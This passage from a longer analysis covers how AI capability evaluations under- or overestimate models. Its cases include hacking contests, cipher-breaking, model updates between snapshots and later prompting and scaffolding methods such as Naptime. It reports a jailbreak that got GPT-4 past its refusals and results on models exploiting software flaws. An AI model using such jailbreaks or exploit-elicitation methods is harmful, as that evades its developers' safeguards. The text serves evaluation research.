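A developer can also invite outsiders to search before or soon after a release. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. Palisade hoped that open competition would bring out hacking abilities that a single team might miss, as had happened with some earlier tests. Each challenge hid a string of text that a contestant could obtain only by exploiting a weakness.

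The first contest had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes for AI teams. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge, and six of those used AI agents. Palisade was one of the six and entered two agents of its own. The second contest was a large annual event with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. Only two AI teams took part, and Palisade was again one of them.

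| AI agent | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | did not enter |
| Palisade, React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade, using Aider | did not enter | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty of the first contest so that their React&Plan agent would solve about half the challenges. They wrote that four agents' scores of 19 highlighted "the power of crowdsourcing". But one of the four was their own agent, which was Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt for this kind of challenge. The contest showed that their expectations had been too low, but they could have discovered this without outsiders. Development time also made little visible difference.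 CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their software and Imperturbable's only 17, although with just 20 challenges, the best agents' scores could not have differed by much.

The second contest is better evidence that outsiders can find more. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished in the top 10% of all teams, while Palisade's best agent solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with external machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. This probably explains most of the difference. However, Palisade's agents could have attempted the other 20 or so challenges normally, so CAI may have had other advantages too.

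Neither contest tested what a large population can find. In the second, the "crowd" was one outside team whose better software raised the chance of success per attempt, not the number of attempts. Palisade invited 14 teams to the first contest, but only two accepted. None of the nine invited companies that specialise in AI hacking took part, though one company came without an invitation. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models of March 2025 were much weaker than today's.

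### The ciphers of autumn 2026

In a more recent example, many more people were searching. *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 coded letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church had to learn "very little" about code-breaking. To verify the result, Church consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

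The timing suggests that the models had improved, rather than that a large number of amateurs had found what a few testers had missed. Earlier in the year, Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), mentioned that AI had failed at a simple puzzle in which numbers stood for letters' positions in the alphabet. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, writes that other leading models had produced no verified solution to an important cipher after several months of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 solved it in 44 minutes at the end of August.

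That cipher consists of two lines of 32 numbers in a book by the seventeenth-century Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. It comes right after 32 short petitions. The model worked out that the first number in a line picks out a word in the first petition, the second number a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. The model then applied the same idea to a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers, using pages instead of petitions, and recovered all but nine letters. This second solution makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke.

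Jaff nevertheless isn't convinced that other models would have failed on this cipher. The clue was simple, and Fable 5.1's main achievement may have been noticing that this puzzle was unusually easy. Jaff had asked it to find a cipher whose answer it could check, and had steered it away from the hardest ones. Church similarly said of the 1809 letter that historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important problems. If hardly anyone had tried to solve a cipher before, its age is weak evidence that it is difficult.

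The number of people also understates how much searching took place. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account from the specialist website Crypto Cellar. Carter Leffer asked the model only to see whether it could break any of the site's unbroken messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model chose the most promising message, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the key, and found it. One request from one person led to a very large number of attempts, and a test team could have paid for the same search without needing a million users.

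For some of the ciphers, it was hard to tell whether a solution was correct. Someone can often force a readable message out of a short cipher by choosing the rules freely, and Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) notes questions about how reliable the AI solutions are. Commenters on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) questioned the Urquhart solution. One linked to a purported refutation, and another cited an unsourced Wikipedia claim that the cipher is missing from the original 1653 book. Jaff had used an 1834 edition. If the cipher was added later, its authorship would be in doubt, but that would not explain how one fixed rule, which anyone can check against the 1834 text, turns 64 numbers into two rhyming lines.

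The autumn's solutions did not overturn the closest earlier test results. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of encrypted postcards, used two older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and mostly simple ciphers. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a benchmark of 191 tasks that involve attacking modern encryption methods. In July, five leading models broke 65% to 86% of the methods with known practical weaknesses. Attacking modern encryption is a different skill from reading a seventeenth-century book cipher, but the testers had already concluded that models were increasingly able to break codes. If developers never tested models on old ciphers, the autumn's solutions reveal a gap in testing rather than an underestimate.

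### When a find counts against the testers

Suppose a team fails at a task in all 2,000 attempts, and a user of the same snapshot later succeeds. The team may have overlooked nothing, and success may just be rare, at 1 in 100,000 attempts. Or the team may have overlooked a method that one user in 1,000 tries and that works half the time, in which case 1 in 2,000 of all users' attempts succeeds.

| Evidence | If success is just rare | If the team overlooked a method |
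|---|---|---|
| At least one success in a million user attempts | over 99.99% likely | almost certain |
| Average successes in a million user attempts | 10 | 500 |
| At least one success in 2,000 randomly chosen user attempts | 2% likely | 63% likely |
| Success when someone repeats the successful attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |

A single success among a million users is almost no evidence that the team overlooked a method, because one is likely whether or not the team did. A success in a random sample of 2,000 user attempts is about 32 times as likely if the team overlooked a method as if it didn't. This is why a success by one outside group, such as CAI's in the second contest, can be stronger evidence about a test than a success by one of a million users.

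Repeating the successful attempt is usually the best check, and often the easiest. Someone can run the same prompt and tools on the same model snapshot 20 times. If about half the runs work, the user had a better method than the team. If the team's stated conditions allowed the tools, budget and skill that method needed, the team's result was too low. If none of the 20 runs works, the original success was probably a rare one, and the team's measured rate may have been correct.

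A success that nobody can repeat still gives a rough estimate of the success rate if the number of attempts is known. If the first success comes after 300,000 independent attempts, the rate is probably between 1 in 6 million and 1 in 100,000. For most user discoveries, though, nobody has counted the attempts.

A team can measure the success rate in 2,000 attempts perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that no user will succeed in a million. Jones and colleagues try to extrapolate from the smaller number to the larger. For a dangerous task, that extrapolation may matter more than the measured rate, because one success can do serious harm and a user who finds a reliable prompt can share it with everyone else.

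## Is it still the same model?

Repeating a user's successful prompt is a good check on an earlier test only if the model is still the one the testers had, and often it isn't. A name such as ChatGPT or Claude covers a series of models, and the developer runs each one with standing instructions, filters and settings that it can change at any time.

Let E be the test result, T the capability of the version that the evaluators tested, and U the capability of the version that people later used, with the tools, budget and users' skill held fixed. Then

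E − U = (E − T) + (T − U)

The left side is the error people see, E − T is the measurement error, and T − U is the change in the model. Suppose a test finds 40 flaws in 100 programs, the tested version could have found 45, and the version on sale finds 60. The test looks 20 points too low, but under-elicitation accounts for only 5 of those points. If the version on sale found 30, the same test would look 10 points too high, even though it understated the tested version's ability by 5.

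| What changes | The test looks too low if | The test looks too high if |
|---|---|---|
| The version, between testing and release | the developer improves the model after the test | the released version is smaller or gets less computation |
| The model, under an unchanged name | an update adds abilities or makes the model readier to use them | an update makes it refuse more or reason less |
| Which model answers a request | a stronger model takes over hard requests | a weaker model takes over some requests |
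| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or reasoning setting | users get more reasoning than testers did | users get less |
| The software that runs the model | it fails during the test | it fails during ordinary use |

### The o1 system card

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages. Evaluators who start before training ends will test a checkpoint that customers never see.

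OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. On some of these tests, o1 did worse than o1-preview, an earlier version. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the argument that followed. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint for dangerous capabilities, that this checkpoint was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

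If so, the card's scores were too low for the model that customers got. OpenAI (2024) allowed itself to deploy a model only if its risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or below. In the card, o1 scored medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Testing the wrong checkpoint would therefore have changed the release decision only if the final model deserved a "high" in some category. Mowshowitz would have been surprised by a "high", but thought o1 might deserve a "medium" in more categories.

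Mowshowitz also suspected under-elicitation. METR, which evaluates AI models, had tested o1 itself and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, with causes such as misuse of the tools provided. Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI's tests had similar problems. The card's scores may therefore have been too low for two reasons, and nobody has published the figures that would separate them. People who cite o1 as evidence that evaluators elicit too little need to know E − T, but they have only a rough idea of E − U.

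### o3 before and after release

OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, scored higher before its release than after. OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The Decoder gives the December score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, as 25.2%. The released model scored closer to 10% when Epoch AI tested it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

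Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. If the larger set contained all 180, the change of questions cannot explain the whole drop from 25.2% to 10%. A score of 25.2% on the smaller set is about 45 problems, so o3 would have scored about 16% on the larger set even if it could solve none of the added ones. With 290 problems, chance alone would rarely turn 16% into 10%.

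Differences in computation and scaffolding probably explain much of the rest of the gap. Epoch AI mentions both as possible causes, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen saying that the December score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Differences in how two organisations run a test may be enough to produce a gap this large, even if the model is the same.

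But the model had changed too. The evidence is clearer on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for most people and were then hard for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, scored both versions itself on its semi-private set of 100 tasks. It reported the December results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the April results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

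| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |

Using 172 times as much computation raised the preview's score by 12 points. The 23-point drop from the preview's lower-compute setting to the released model's medium setting is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. The released model also had less computation available. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks but had not trained the released model directly on them. Nobody has measured these effects separately, and outsiders can't because OpenAI never released the preview.

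The April results are also incomplete. At the high reasoning setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the earliest answers were more often correct.

The December scores may well have been accurate for the preview, but they were much too high as a forecast of what customers would get four months later. The o3 case shows that early results don't always err on the low side, and it is a reason not to blame the evaluators for every overestimate.

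All of these scores are now out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series. But the numbers in announcements still change. Fortune (2026) compared copies of the Astra announcement and found that one score for Anthropic's rival Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% the next day. An advance draft had given Astra's score as 98.6%. OpenAI said it was normal to adjust figures between draft and publication as it verified them.

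Benchmarks also change. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June update corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. A FrontierMath score from 2025 and one from late 2026 come from different tests, even if the model is identical.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. The first version of the paper tested whether each snapshot could tell if 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Many users had already complained that GPT-4 was getting worse, and this seemed to prove it.

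In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version had almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Neither version was testing whether the numbers were prime. In the transcripts they read, the March version listed the possible divisors but skipped the divisions.

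Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised paper gives these results for GPT-4:

| Snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

A simple shortcut would do almost as well on composites as the March version, which scored 70.4%, so that score may not reflect real ability. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of these composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected those and guessed "prime" for everything else would get about 84% of the whole test right, matching the March version's score. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors, so the last digit could not identify composites in their test. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers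 and judged the reasoning mostly sound, but eight answers are weak evidence against a shortcut that fits the totals so closely.

The results on another task in the revised paper are harder to explain as guessing. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June.

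The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged over 2,000 characters, while the June version mostly gave just a number. Without the request for steps, the two versions did about equally badly, at 27% and 32%. The June version had at least stopped writing out the steps that made the March version accurate, but it may still have been able to. Narayanan and Kapoor's central point is that people easily confuse a model's behavior with its capability. They argue that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in an expensive first stage of training, which the developer doesn't repeat, and that cheaper later training changes which capabilities it displays. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that people needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. To confirm this for happy numbers, someone would have to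 find a prompt that made the June version reason and see whether its accuracy recovered.

Whether GPT-4 got better or worse at programming problems depended on the grading. The share of its programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share rose from 52% to 70%. A March evaluation would therefore seem to overestimate the June version under the first method and underestimate it under the second.

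Updates can also make evidence of a dangerous ability harder to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, on 100 questions that GPT-4 was supposed to refuse. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. Someone who tried in June to repeat a user's jailbreak from March could easily have failed, and might have wrongly concluded that the user had been lucky or had made it up.

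### When the model stays the same but the service changes

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear to freeze. In Anthropic's own tests, the change had reduced quality only slightly. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

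The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it deleted earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its previous choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt for the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

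For several days in early April, two people using Claude Opus 4.6 in the same program could get different results. One might have high effort and a fresh session, while the other had medium effort and a session that kept losing its reasoning. People who called the model directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use it, had neither problem. A pre-release test score for Opus 4.6 would look too high compared with the second person's results.

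This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in saying that it never intentionally degrades its models. But the account is specific and includes unflattering details, such as the week it took to find the bug. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff missed the problems partly because they were using different builds from the public. Pre-release evaluation carries the same risk, since even a thorough test of a model can miss problems in the product that the public uses.

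Developers can also send a request to another model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 passes some requests on sensitive subjects to a weaker model and tells the user when it does. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback.

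That small share can greatly affect the success rate in some subjects. Suppose the strong model succeeds at 80% of tasks and the weaker one at 60%. If 5% of requests chosen at random go to the weaker model, the overall success rate falls only to 79%. But if those 5% include every biology question, the success rate in biology falls to 60%, and biologists will think the pre-release score was too high.

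At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard, invisible to users, on requests for help building advanced AI models. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), says Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests, by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, rather than hand them to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Before that, a researcher who found Fable 5 disappointing at AI development could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had restricted it.

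Faults in the serving software can lower a model's test score. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on 48 of its hardest problems in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of them, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong. The model solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. That is unlikely for problems this hard, but it can't be ruled out from the published score.

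### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest way to detect a change in a model is to ask it the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. Because answers also vary by chance, the comparison needs a baseline for how much they differ when the same version is asked twice. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7% of the June version's differed, so most of the 27% was a real change.

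Small changes in accuracy are much harder to detect. If a model gets about half the questions right, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 4,400 independent questions per version. Testing both versions on the same questions can reduce that number, but a typical benchmark of a few hundred questions would still often miss a drop that small.

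Statistical tests on the distribution of answers can be more sensitive because they don't depend on whether an answer is correct. An auditor might ask a model 100 times each month to pick a number from 1 to 10. If it picks 7 in 60 of the answers one month and in 40 the next, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 comparisons. For longer answers, the auditor chooses a measure of how different two sets of text are, then mixes the sets and splits them at random thousands of times. If the random splits rarely differ as much as the original sets did, something has changed.

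Some APIs also report the probabilities behind each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one first token from 60% to 58%. An auditor who could see only the answers would need about 9,500 answers from each version to detect this change reliably. With the probabilities, a few queries may be enough, as long as numerical variations between servers are well below two percentage points. The method is cheap enough to run every hour, but it works only if the developer reveals the probabilities.

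Even a perfect detector of this kind shows only that something has changed. A harmless hardware change might trigger it, and a large shift in style may leave the model's abilities intact. The detector also covers only the access route and topics the auditor checks. Someone who sent fixed queries to Anthropic's API that spring would have found nothing wrong, because the problems were in Claude Code. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 queries has only about a 26% chance of including an affected one, and a single weak answer would look like random variation.

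Records of real work can reveal changes that fixed queries miss. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but it describes similar symptoms. However, the work itself also changes. If programmers give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it, its results may get worse even if the service stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a related explanation for the complaints of 2023, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it.

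### Snapshots, retirement and open weights

Many developers let API customers choose a fixed snapshot. If a user's prompt works on the same snapshot that failed a test, a later update to the model cannot be the reason. The system prompt, reasoning setting, filters and serving software may still differ, so the user and the evaluators have to compare those too. A fixed snapshot doesn't help if the evaluators tested an earlier checkpoint that was never offered to customers, as apparently happened with o1.

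Snapshots also don't last. Normal Tech complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which made research on them hard to reproduce. Once a developer retires a model, the old test result E survives, but nobody outside the company can measure T. If a newer version then succeeds, researchers can still estimate E − U, but not how much of it was the evaluators' error. Saved transcripts help establish what the model did, but not what it would have done with a better prompt, so nobody can check a claim of under-elicitation unless someone has kept the model.

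When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can keep a copy and run it years later, even if the developer has retired the model. The service can still vary between the companies that host the model, which may compress its weights to save memory, format prompts differently or have unreliable servers. Epoch AI ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a hosting company, Fireworks, instead of the developer's own API. The model did equally well on both on public benchmarks, but so many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch AI took a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but the retries kept failed requests from lowering it.

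Publishing the weights also lets users train the model further. If a modified copy succeeds at a task, that does not show that the version the evaluators tested could do the same, even if both have the same name. Running the original weights with a newer scaffold keeps the model the same but changes its tools.

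## Could evaluators have used the tools that came later?

Suppose evaluators conclude in March that a model can't do a task, and in September someone gets the same snapshot to do it with a new method. Whether the March conclusion was wrong depends on what a competent team would have found with the methods available in March. No such team ran the test, so people have to infer its result from the other methods in use at the time.

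A later success can reveal a testing error, in which evaluators under-elicited the model at the time of the test, or a forecasting error, in which someone underestimated how well the model would do later.

### Four classes of later method

| Status of the method at the time of the test | What a later success shows |
|---|---|
| In use | A testing error, if the stated conditions allowed the method |
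| Possible with existing means, but nobody had thought of it | A forecasting error, if the evaluator expected the limit to last; a testing error only if the evaluator claimed to cover every possible prompt |
| Not yet built | A forecasting error, if the forecast covered the period in which the tool appeared; otherwise neither |
| Dependent on a later model | Neither, for the old model on its own; a forecasting error if the forecast covered its use alongside newer models |

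If someone discovers a prompt two years after a model was tested, that prompt would also have worked on the same model during testing. A tester who claimed that no prompt could get the model to do the task was therefore wrong at the time. Testers can avoid this error by reporting only what they measured, such as "our best prompts succeeded 8% of the time."

A method that involves a newer model belongs in the last class only if it needs that model while it runs. If a newer model plans each step for an older one, part of the success is due to the newer model. But if the newer model only helped someone find a better prompt, the older model does the task alone. The original testers could have used that prompt, although they had little chance of finding it.

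### Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, did badly on arithmetic word problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for the largest original version on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems. It got 3.3% right when asked directly and 8.1% when the prompt included eight solved examples. When the examples also showed the working, it got 44.3%. The improvement required only the idea of showing the model how to reason, not new software or further training.

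Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" helped even without examples. It raised the original GPT-3's score from 3.3% to 19.0%. The better-known increase, from 17.7% to 78.7%, was measured on a later model that OpenAI had trained further, so it overstates what testers could have found in 2020.

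A few people had the idea earlier. *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, an early forum discussion, includes an example of GPT-3 reasoning in steps, and one participant wrote that finding the right prompts was "not trivial". Kojima and colleagues also credit a 2021 paper with a similar phrase, though that paper did not test it across a range of tasks. Even a tester who knew the phrase could have dropped it too soon, because on one set of common-sense questions it lowered the later model's score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

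The first successful wording could still be improved. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for better phrases and found one that raised the score from 78.7% to 82.0%. With eight worked examples, the same model scored 93.0%.

A tester who recorded a low arithmetic score for GPT-3 in 2020 made at most a forecasting error, and only if they expected the score to last. After step-by-step prompting was published in January 2022, a tester who left it out was ignoring an available method.

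### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

More than two years after that, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could exploit flaws in short programs. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, point out that the prompt required a bare answer in a fixed format. The model could not write out any reasoning or run the program to check its answer. Their scaffold, Naptime, allowed both and gave the model a debugger and a Python interpreter.

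Besides the rise from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, Glazunov and Brand announced one from 24% to 76% on a harder set of memory flaws. Both final scores come from GPT-4 Turbo with 20 attempts per program. They also reran the original prompt, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
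|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Harder memory flaws, with better crash detection | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, without an easy shortcut | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

These are average scores rather than shares of programs exploited, because the buffer overflow test gives half marks for partial success. Every solution the original prompt produced in the reruns was partial.

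The evidence for the buffer overflow gain is strong, because the model, tasks and scoring were the same and most of the gain appears with a single attempt. A Naptime attempt can take up to 16 steps, so it uses more compute than one answer to the original prompt, but 20 answers to the original prompt still scored only 20%.

The other gain is much less clear. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Bhatt and colleagues' paper, so the 24% apparently belongs to another model. Glazunov and Brand then added software that makes memory errors crash a program more consistently, which doubled the score to 32% without Naptime. Naptime added only four points with one attempt. With 20 attempts it added 34 points, for a score of 76%, but many of the programs had an unintended easy solution, and the score fell to 55% when that was removed.

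The original testers had access to most of what Naptime used. Step-by-step reasoning was well known, and debuggers and Python are ordinary tools. Google did not make Naptime public until June 2024, two months after *CyberSecEval 2*, but had been working on it since mid-2023. A simpler scaffold that let the model reason and run the program would probably have produced part of the gain.

Whether the 5% was a testing error depends on how people read it. It was roughly right for GPT-4 Turbo with default settings, which Bhatt and colleagues said they used for each model, but far too low as an estimate of what the model could do with the tools of April 2024. Bhatt and colleagues also concluded more broadly that models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence "in their present states". Glazunov and Brand largely agreed, despite the 100%. They thought such tools needed substantial progress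 before they would matter to security researchers' daily work.

The correction had a similar flaw. Naptime's prompt didn't include an instruction to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, improved its score on buffer overflows with 20 attempts from at most 26% to 72%.

Publishing a better method does not ensure that testers use it. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that Meta's next round of tests, CyberSecEval 3, used minimal scaffolding when measuring whether its Llama models could carry out attacks on their own. Meta acknowledged this limitation but still concluded that the models posed no such risk.

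### From 40% to 92% on InterCode-CTF

Petrov and Volkov cite a second revision, on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for beginners. In their summary, the reported success rate with GPT-4o rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. The original papers show that several things changed besides the method.

The 40% comes from a workshop paper, *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023). They tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from a competition for high school students, with a simple prompt and ten turns per puzzle. The 92% comes from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). They used GPT-4o, a newer model, allowed five attempts, and left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available.

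Turtayev and colleagues also ran the old set-up on the remaining 85 puzzles. GPT-4o solved 30% with one attempt and 50% with ten. The closest comparison is between the 43 puzzles it solved in ten attempts with the old set-up and the 79 solved in five with the new one. The method made a large difference, and GPT-4o's score with one attempt was lower than the published 40%. But the 92% does not show how well the GPT-4 of 2023 would have done with the same help.

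Memorised answers probably explain little of this. Turtayev and colleagues saw signs that the puzzles had partly leaked into the models' training data, but when they told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, and seven of those puzzles looked easy anyway.

Their best version solved 81 puzzles, with OpenAI's o1-preview doing the planning for GPT-4o. They then changed one feature at a time:

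| Change to the best version | Puzzles solved, out of 85 | Status of the feature in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 | Dependent on a later model |
| No planning | 78 | In use |
| No extra software installed | 78 | In use |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | In use |
| No automatic formatting of commands | 73 | Not yet built (a feature of GPT-4o) |

The later model added only two solved puzzles. The table leaves out ReAct, which Turtayev and colleagues considered their most important improvement. In ReAct, the model writes down a thought before each action. The method was in use in 2023, and the group that reported the 40% had already applied it to other programming tasks in *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023).

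The 40% was thus probably well below what GPT-4 could have done at the time, and anyone who took it as a limit was mistaken. The workshop paper did not present it as one. It called its findings preliminary, described GPT-4 as tested "out of the box", and proposed trying other reasoning methods next.

The better method also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Turtayev and colleagues tried a more elaborate technique, Tree of Thoughts, which explores several approaches at once, and it did no better. A team in 2023 would also have had to spend time on methods that brought no improvement, without knowing which published method would work best.

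A success with a new tool also doesn't prove that the tool was necessary. *EnIGMA* describes an agent with purpose-built tools for connecting to servers and debugging programs. The agent solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF puzzles, which suggested that earlier testers had lacked tools nobody had built yet. Turtayev and colleagues then solved 81 of 85 puzzles, or 95%, without such tools. The two scores use different sets of puzzles, but even if all 72 that EnIGMA solved were among the 85, it would have scored only 85%.

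The 40% and 5% figures both came from evaluations done when OpenAI's models were already on sale. OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4o is a closer test of the pre-release question. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of high-school-level hacking tasks. Turtayev and colleagues regard their result as contradicting OpenAI's, but the tasks were different, and OpenAI had already allowed ten attempts, standard security tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use. The gap between 19% and 92% could come from easier puzzles, a better agent or both. Running the new agent on OpenAI's tasks would help separate these explanations.

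### What evaluators owe

People generally agree that evaluators should use the well-known methods available at the time, but they disagree about whether evaluators should also allow for methods that don't exist yet.

The case for measuring only what is possible on the test date is that other people can check the result by repeating the test. A forecast can't be checked until later, and a tester who has to allow for techniques not yet invented could justify almost any number. If the forecast turns out too high, a developer may have withheld a useful model because of a technique that was never developed.

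But a release decision applies for as long as people use the model. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back when someone finds a better method. If it bases the decision only on what the model could do on one day, it is in effect forecasting that methods won't improve.

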